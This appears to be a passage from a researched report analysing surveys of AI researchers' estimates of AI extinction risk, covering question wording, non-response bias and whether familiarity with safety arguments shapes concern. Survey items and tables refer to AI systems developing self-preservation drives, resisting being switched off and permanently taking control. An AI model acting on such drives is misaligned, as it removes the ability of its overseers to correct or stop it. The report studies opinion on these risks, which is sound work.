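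Most of the increase came before the 2022 survey, which ended in early August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the publicity that followed the release can't have caused that part of the increase. With 167 and 263 answers, a difference of 19 points is unlikely to be due to chance, at least if the two groups represented their field equally well. The rise from 68 to 70 per cent could easily be due to chance.

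A researcher can want more safety research and still dismiss the risk of extinction. AI Impacts defined safety research as any AI research that aims mainly to minimise the potential risks of AI systems, not to improve their capabilities. A researcher concerned only about biased hiring programs could therefore answer "much more". In 2023 AI Impacts gave half of the respondents an extra example about bias, but this did not affect the results.

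The surveys also asked more narrowly about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that, with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Some may have believed that little progress was possible yet, or that their own research was more pressing. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022, although respondents in both years rated the problem as more important and more urgent than those in 2016 had.

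### What researchers worry about most

Researchers who put the chance of extinction at 5 or 10 per cent may still worry more about other risks. In a 2023 survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion followed at 79 per cent. For two scenarios, 73 per cent said the same: dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and rulers using AI to control their populations.

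The order was much the same in 2024. False information was at 83 per cent, and two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals were at 46 and 43 per cent. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might worry someone because it seems especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which. Someone who considers deepfakes a certain nuisance and runaway AI an unlikely catastrophe could rate the two as equally concerning.

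Only 3 per cent of the more than 4,000 researchers surveyed for *What are AI researchers worried about?* named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question, Portfolio reports. Portfolio is right that this does not refute the AI Impacts figures. Marta, for example, would match the 2023 median but would not be among the 3 per cent. Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind first, so respondents may leave out a worry they would have ticked on a list.

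AI experts are more hopeful than the public about the effect of AI. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55 per cent of the 671 respondents who were asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. They can't all have been referring to concerns about extinction, given the probabilities that respondents themselves assigned to it.

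Researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. AI Impacts asked which global rate over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future:

| Preferred rate | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than now | 35% | 34% |
| The current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster than now | 39% | 34% |

The share of all respondents who wanted progress to be "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent, while the total share who wanted it to be slower at all hardly changed.

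Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a later survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The incidents of 2026 may well have changed some minds. However, asking which speed makes a person feel optimistic is different from asking whether the most advanced projects should slow down or stop. A researcher might want slower frontier models but faster progress in medical imaging.

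### Other groups of researchers

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. They drew on an estimated 6,323 people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, of whom 327 took part. The survey asked whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six per cent agreed and 64 per cent disagreed.

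A person might call an outcome "plausible" whether they think its chance is one in a hundred or one in three. The statement also covers more than loss of control. Someone who worries that a faulty warning system could start a nuclear war by mistake could agree with it without believing that AI will ever escape human direction. Still, more than a third of a group of researchers who worked mostly on language thought a disaster of that size was plausible.

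A 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors asked the vaguer question of how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Seventy-two per cent were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17 per cent somewhat or extremely pessimistic. An optimist on this question may still see a real chance of catastrophe, as nearly half of the optimists in the ESPAI did.

Surveys of conference authors include many people educated in China, but the ESPAI results group them with graduates from the rest of Asia. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others, by 11 years according to the preprint of the 2023 results (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). This difference in expected timing does not show whether they think HLMI is more dangerous. The Asian group also includes Chinese graduates who now work in California, so the comparison is a poor substitute for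 a survey of researchers working in China.

### Risk specialists and forecasters

AI Impacts requires respondents to its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to have a recent paper at one of its chosen venues. That paper could be about image compression, and the respondent may have thought little about human extinction. The survey is therefore a good source on what ordinary machine learning researchers believe, but publishing in the field doesn't train them to forecast extinction risk.

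*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed 272 experts chosen for their work on AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. All the participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years or produced at least three substantial works on it, and 228 had done both. Among those who stated their employer, 45 per cent worked at universities and 4 per cent (nine people) at frontier AI companies. Of those who gave a region, 79 per cent were from North America or Europe and 8 per cent from Asia.

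Fewer than half of the respondents, 46 per cent, listed expertise in AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. More listed expertise in the lack of transparency in AI systems (60 per cent) and in failures of governance (57 per cent).

The study also covered who would be harmed and who should act, which a single probability of disaster does not show. MIT's page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines exposure as how far an actor interacts with or depends on AI, and sensitivity as how badly a hazard would harm that actor. Responsibility combines whether the actor ought to lead the effort against a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. For example, a hospital that relies on a program to read scans could be highly exposed and sensitive, while the company that built the program might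 bear more of the responsibility.

Superforecasters qualify through their record, not their subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 88 of them, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 general experts on existential risk how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians with their 95 per cent confidence intervals, which reflect how much each median might have varied with a different sample of similar people:

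| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times that of the superforecasters, but even the superforecasters' figure is more than 1 in 300. A good forecasting record is also weaker evidence of accuracy on this question than on most, because superforecasters earn their reputation on events that people can check within a few years, and no one would be left to reward a correct prediction of extinction.

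In late spring 2026, the institute asked about a wider range of disasters. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of an article by the news agency, describes the question as asking how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, roughly 800 million people. Bloomberg considered the institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to forecast such events. It thought AI would "probably not" kill everyone, but found the chances worryingly high.

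The institute's 2026 question, unlike its 2022 question, counts a terrible pandemic that humanity survives. Neither covers a future in which nobody dies but machines permanently run the world, an outcome that the general question in AI Impacts' ESPAI includes. A researcher who expects machines to take over peacefully would therefore appear very worried in the ESPAI and hardly worried in the institute's figures.

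## Why the survey figures differ

In one survey, 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, while in another, 51 per cent gave human extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. The same people could give both results, because someone can think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about something else.

### Greatest worry and probability

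Suppose 100 researchers each see a 10 per cent chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, and an 80 per cent chance that criminals use it for a very damaging cyberattack within ten years. All of them worry most about the cyberattack. In a survey on the probability of extinction or disempowerment, 100 per cent of them would give at least 10 per cent. In a survey on their greatest worry, 0 per cent would name existential risk. If three of them came to worry most about existential risk instead, the second figure would rise to 3 per cent and the first would stay at 100 per cent.

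A small real survey shows the same pattern. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9 per cent named misuse as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2 per cent named effects on the economy and institutions. That leaves at most 33.9 per cent for all other dangers, including AI with the wrong goals. Yet more than 40 per cent put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher. So at least 6 per cent of the respondents gave a probability that high but named misuse or effects on the economy and institutions as the main danger.

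Some respondents may have been thinking of a catastrophe caused by misuse. The general extinction question in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) also covers misuse, so a researcher who worries most about engineered viruses might answer 10 per cent for that reason.

The answers are consistent, but they may not be well considered. A 10 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths comes to 800 million expected deaths, far more than a cyberattack would cause, so anyone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first. The invented researchers may be ranking them some other way, as Marta did when she put extinction well below voice fraud, or they may not believe their own 10 per cent the way they believe a weather forecast.

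### Versions of the extinction question

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of its three direct questions about extinction, so differences between the groups' answers must come from the wording or chance. The share who gave a probability of at least 10 per cent was 47 per cent for the general question, 41 per cent for the one with a deadline and 51 per cent for the one about control.

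With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a six-point gap only about one time in eighty, so the deadline probably did lower the answers, as it should. The control version should have had lower answers than the general one, but its answers were higher. Chance would produce that four-point gap about one time in ten. If the gap is real, naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

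The format of the question seems to matter more than these changes of wording. When respondents divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the mean for the worst outcome was 9 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent on the general extinction question. The five-outcome question tells respondents to assume that HLMI exists, which should, if anything, raise their estimates. Perhaps people give a disaster a lower probability when they also have to divide the total among four other outcomes. The median was 5 per cent on both questions, so the difference appears only in the means.

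AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other terrible outcomes in their comments, and AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of it. Headlines that report the figure as the chance of extinction therefore overstate what respondents said.

### All tasks and all occupations

Respondents also give different dates for the arrival of very capable machines depending on how the question describes the machines. The table shows the year by which their combined forecast gives a 50 per cent chance of machines that can do every task (HLMI) and of machines that can do every occupation. The figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

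| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, they can presumably do the surgeon's job, so the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close together.

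Differences in how AI Impacts asked the questions may explain part of the gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for four particular jobs and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first probably leads people to give a later date.

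Smaller changes to a question also affect the answers. The 2023 survey asked some respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was to be feasible by certain years, and asked others how many years it would take for the chance to reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance after 34 years, and the second group's after 17.

If researchers had a settled view of when such machines would arrive, these changes would hardly affect their answers. Most respondents probably work out a date when they see the question, using whatever it brings to mind. The answers also look like rough guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI, reports that the median respondent in 2016 put a 10 per cent chance of full automation 50 years away, a 50 per cent chance 100 years away and a 90 per cent chance 200 years away. The beliefs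 still carry some information, since hardly anyone thinks the machines are a thousand years away. The 56-year gap between the answers for two descriptions of nearly the same event is a better guide to their precision than the five years by which the HLMI date moved between 2023 and 2024.

Question wording also gets lost when others report the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the 2023 gap but defines HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's much older survey and sets a far lower standard. A long gap would be much less puzzling under that definition.

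### People who did not reply

AI Impacts invited 19,874 addresses in 2024 and about a tenth replied. Of the 1,489 people who answered one of the extinction questions, 51 per cent, or about 759, gave at least 10 per cent. Let *r* be the fraction of the people invited who answered, *s* the share of those answers that were at least 10 per cent, and *u* the share of the others who would have given at least 10 per cent. Among everyone invited, the share is then

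*rs* + (1 − *r*)*u*

The response rate, *r*, is 1,489 / 19,874, or about 0.075, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent, *s*, is 0.51. The share among everyone invited is therefore about 0.038 + 0.925*u*, where *u* is the unknown share of non-respondents who would have given at least 10 per cent. If none of them would have, the overall share is about 4 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is about 96 per cent. AI Impacts invited some people by mistake, but allowing for them only narrows the range to about 5 to 95 per cent. The usual margin of error for 1,489 answers, about 2.5 points either way, assumes that respondents are a random sample of those invited.

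Although neither extreme is likely, the bounds show that the result for all the invited researchers depends on an assumption about those who did not respond. A reader can then ask what evidence supports that assumption.

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 round, argued that many researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies to this kind of criticism with several pieces of evidence, mostly from 2023:

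- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. About 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and many of them probably did so before the page that mentioned extinction.
- Only 10.3 per cent said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so AI safety specialists can't have been a large part of the sample.
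- Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median on the direct extinction questions, 5 per cent, as everybody else.
- People with first degrees from Asia replied less often than average and gave higher probabilities, so that imbalance makes the results too low.

This is good evidence against the theory that the result came mostly from worried specialists, but weaker evidence about researchers who find the subject silly. Even the respondents who had hardly thought about smarter machines agreed to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about the future of AI. Colleagues who had thought about it just as little but considered such surveys nonsense may have ignored the invitation.

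In the 2023 survey, about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If 48 per cent of non-respondents would have said the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5 per cent. A ten-point difference between respondents and non-respondents is plausible, so AI Impacts is too confident when it calls the 5 per cent median robust. But for the share among everyone invited to be as low as one in five, only about 13 per cent of non-respondents could hold that view. A difference of about 45 points seems unlikely, because most people in both groups didn't know what the survey was about when they decided whether to take it.

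AI Impacts also mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that perhaps 10 per cent of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. If all of these people would have given very low probabilities and the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents, the 58 per cent from 2023 would drop to 53, still a majority, and the 51 per cent from 2024 would drop to 46. It is therefore much safer to say that a large minority of researchers give at least 10 per cent than that half of them do.

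AI Impacts could test its assumption by comparing people who answered at once with those who needed several reminders. If unconcerned researchers are harder to recruit, the late respondents should be less concerned on average. AI Impacts has suggested paying some people far more than the usual $50 to see whether the results change.

The same problem may be worse in the survey with the 3 per cent figure. That survey is very probably the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, with about 4,250 respondents, whose methods AI Impacts compares with its own. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but the response rate is easy to check. Only 4 per cent of the people invited replied, and O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

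A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer to nearly the same extinction question was between 40 and 60 per cent, and their mean was 50.5 per cent. The survey also offered ranges instead of a blank box, changed the wording slightly and took place more than two years after the 2023 ESPAI, so self-selection can't explain the whole difference.

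AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample has too few researchers from frontier AI companies. Nobody knows how much this changes the extinction figures. In 2023 the medians for industry and university respondents were both at least 5 per cent, but "industry" includes thousands of people who have never worked on a frontier model. The effect on forecast dates is easier to guess. Portfolio reports that the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. If researchers at those companies agree with the heads, a sample with more of these researchers would give earlier dates.

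### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who wanted the people around high-risk AI to work as a high-reliability organisation, was invited to take the ESPAI in 2023. He read the questions and declined because of what they asked, which makes him the kind of non-respondent the survey's critics have in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his reasons.

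He thought that many of the questions reflected the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. For some, respondents had to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk and policies to reduce it. He also doubted that most respondents were doing careful analysis, and they did not have to justify their numbers.

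Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that busy senior people would be missing from the results. They may be, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate would not fix that, because AI Impacts does not invite people who publish only at those conferences.

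Grace answers that the public needs to know whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask them. The results disprove the earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it. She also points out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as false information, before they saw any mention of extinction. Some of her funders have also supported campaigns about existential risk, but she says that money for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please them. Much of the money is used to pay respondents, which is meant to reduce bias.

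Dietterich's complaint about HLMI applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the three direct ones. Two of those are about "future AI advances" and presuppose no particular level of capability. The third, the control version, presupposes "future advanced AI systems", but not machines that can do every task. He also exaggerates when he says almost any answer would sound alarming. Respondents could answer zero, and the survey would have been very reassuring if nearly all of them had.

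Dietterich's point about risk analysis is stronger. An engineer who claims that a valve fails once in a million hours can be made to show her calculations, but the ESPAI's respondents can't. Grace accepts much of this, and calls the answers rough estimates that should lead to more careful work. The survey can therefore be good evidence of what researchers think but poor evidence of what will happen. Grace and Dietterich disagree mainly about whether publishing researchers' opinions leads people to mistake them for evidence of what will happen. The headlines of January 2024 announcing a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity suggest that Dietterich was right to worry.

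### Very small probabilities

Few people have practice telling a 1 per cent chance from a 0.01 per cent chance. A researcher who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely might write "1" or "5" just because the survey asks for a percentage.

Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in an experiment reported in 2023. According to AI Impacts, they first gave a group of people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those people gave when asked in the usual way. A millionfold drop would turn an estimate of 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million.

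A government might use these numbers to decide how much to spend on prevention. If extinction means 8 billion deaths, a 5 per cent chance comes to 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 20 million comes to 400. The first figure would justify almost any expense, while the second would make preventing extinction a lower priority than ladder safety.

AI Impacts doubts that the experiment undermines its results. A respondent whose real estimate is one in a million would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. Many others wrote 10, 20 or 50, and it would be odd if all of them meant something tiny. One would expect people who have thought a lot about smarter machines to have discovered such a mistake, but their numbers are similar to or slightly higher than those of people who haven't. As far as AI Impacts knows, nobody else has found the effect.

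These are reasonable replies, especially for the higher answers. But the experiment doesn't show which method is closer to what people think. A percentage box may suggest numbers between 1 and 100, and a lightning strike suggests numbers in the hundreds of thousands. A better experiment would test AI researchers and separate the effect of the "1 in X" format from the effect of the examples. Some would see the lightning example, some a likelier event, such as drawing an ace from a pack of cards, and some no example. If the answers changed with the examples, it would mean that respondents had no stable number in mind.

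Survey organisations can also misstate their own percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, the institute's report first presented this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the mistake. An expert could be certain that about a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" while personally thinking that rapid progress had almost no chance.

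Some critics would stop using such figures altogether. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, citing WIRED, reports that Heidy Khlaaf, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers, such as AI in nuclear operations, need rigorous assessment. In Breezyscroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres objects that polls of AI experts have a poor record of predicting breakthroughs. Grace answers the objection about evidence by arguing that governments already bet on guesses about the future whenever they speed up or regulate a technology, so they may as well look at the guesses of people who know something about it. She has also said that a widespread belief in a "non-minuscule risk" matters more than the exact percentage.

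The percentages show that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but they probably can't support a stronger conclusion. They are far too unstable to use in calculating expected deaths.

### Comparisons that are still useful

A comparison between two surveys can be sound even if both figures are wrong. If both surveys ask the same question and unconcerned researchers are equally reluctant to reply to each, the two results have roughly the same error, and subtracting one from the other removes most of it.

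The shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 passes this test. In response to the same questions, the expected date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for all occupations. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and the venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 can't explain them, since researchers who published there held similar opinions to the rest. Neither 2047 nor 2116 is reliable as a date, but researchers clearly came to expect both milestones sooner.

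The rise in support for safety research, from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022, is also fairly reliable, because both surveys drew respondents from the same two conferences. The decline in optimism is fairly reliable too. The median researcher gave an extremely good outcome a 20 per cent chance in 2016 but only 10 per cent in 2022 and 2023, although some of that drop may come from people's preference for round numbers.

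The increase in extinction estimates between 2023 and 2024 is much less certain. The share of respondents who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more rose by four or five percentage points, while the response rate fell from about 15 to 10 per cent. A slightly different mix of respondents could easily account for the rise.

Comparing the ESPAI with the Harvard audience, or with the survey of greatest worries, is a poor way to tell who is more concerned, because the questions, samples and dates all differ. Superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question in 2022, so wording can't explain why the experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups were small, however.

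Groups within a single survey are easier to compare, since they received the same invitation and, if AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the same mixture of questions. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI sooner than those with first degrees from North America, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of who replied in one year. AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines, which allows a similar comparison between people who know the subject well and people who have hardly considered it.

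## Familiarity with the arguments and reasoned disagreement

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe believe that their unconcerned colleagues have never properly heard the arguments for worrying about one. Some of those colleagues reply that they know the arguments and find them weak. If researchers are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, then those who do know them should be more worried, hearing them should make people more worried, and people who have studied the subject should mostly agree. None of this need be true if researchers have weighed the arguments and rejected them.

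In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction as everyone else, which is slight evidence against ignorance as the explanation for disagreement about the risk. But someone can think about such machines for years without reading what safety researchers write about them. Field (2025) tried to measure familiarity with safety researchers' ideas more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

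### Field's survey

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, or about 10 per cent. Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and 20 LinkedIn contacts, and found most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety.

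Respondents first rated how well they knew four ordinary machine learning terms and four terms from AI safety. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from objections researchers had raised in earlier interviews. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

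| Statement (some shortened) | Agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
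| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
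| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field's abstract gives the top figure as 78 per cent rather than 77, but either figure shows less alarm than it seems to. Since 77 per cent of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate them, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements. The two opinions are compatible, just as a chemist can think the public exaggerates the danger of a factory and still expect the people who run it to worry about explosions.

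Field found that certain answers tended to go together, and he describes two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" think that it will have no goals of its own, that someone can always turn it off and that the risks are overstated. They tend to want AGI sooner. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop drives for self-preservation, and they want more caution. But Field counted two answers as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other, so plenty of respondents must have mixed the two views.

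Few respondents knew the safety terms well. One such term was instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any goal will also pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. An agent whose only goal is to finish a calculation will finish sooner with more computers, and won't finish at all if someone switches it off. About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21 per cent knew it fairly well or well. (The abstract mistakenly says that only 21 per cent had heard of it.) Many were also weak on terms from their own field, and 41 per cent knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses.

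Respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to say that people overstate the risks. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Of those who knew the term at least fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

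### Which causes which

Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his correlations would look much the same if concern led to familiarity. Researchers who already find powerful AI alarming have a reason to read about it, and they learn the terms as they read. A taste for abstract argument could also produce both familiarity and concern, by leading researchers to read the theoretical papers and find them convincing.

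Including the safety researchers also distorts the comparison, because they know the terms from their work and most of them chose it because they were worried. Their averages in Field's table are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If so, none of them can have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because their average rating for that statement was 1.29.

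About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, so the 15 per cent who agreed about the off switch were roughly four people. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the share who agreed to four in 19, or 21 per cent. The gap with the less familiar respondents would fall from 26 points to 20, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

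Knowing a term is different from knowing the argument. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, but only 37 per cent knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so at least 14 per cent accepted much of the idea without knowing its name.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems, and Field included a small one. He gave each respondent one of four short readings at random, then had them rate the statements again. Three of the readings were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect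 as the WIRED article.

Only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 for each reading, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for knowing a subject. Some respondents' comments do sound like reasoned rejection. One found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extending a trend on a graph into the future.

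The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others did. A sceptic could therefore also reverse Field's explanation and suggest that they worry because they don't understand the technology, but the evidence for this is no better than the evidence for Field's explanation.

### Attempts to change minds

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates raised two arguments with them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended. The second, essentially instrumental convergence, was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

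About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment, the narrower problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. They were divided on both arguments. Those who disagreed usually gave reasons, for example that developers would solve the problem in their normal work, that testing would catch it, or that nobody would give a system such a badly designed objective. Many also assumed that someone else was taking care of it.

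Of the 58 people Gates asked, 24 said they had changed their mind about something during the interview, though Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated. Five or six months later, 51 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said they had done something new at work as a result. These are large effects for one conversation, but they are self-reported, and a "lasting effect" need not mean more concern about AI risk. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, which should have reduced bias, but very few people accepted it, and Gates thinks those who did were friendlier than average.

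*Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, an analysis of the same interviews, reports that researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to sympathise with the arguments. Those who had not may have been more likely to report a lasting effect.

Newcomers also changed their views most at the Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Both men co-wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people were present, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

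| How much they already knew of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, though 61 per cent of people didn't change their answer. Twenty per cent of self-described experts lowered their estimates, but that was only two people, so the figure means little.

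The pattern fits the idea that hearing the arguments matters most to people who don't know them. But newcomers may also follow whoever is speaking, and a good sceptical speaker might have moved them just as far in the other direction. Before the event, people's familiarity with the arguments was not significantly associated with how worried they were. This is only weak evidence against ignorance as the main explanation, because everyone had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Only eight of the 89 were academic researchers in any subject.

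### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the best test of whether informed people come to agree. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and eleven concerned specialists. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to find the specialists. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

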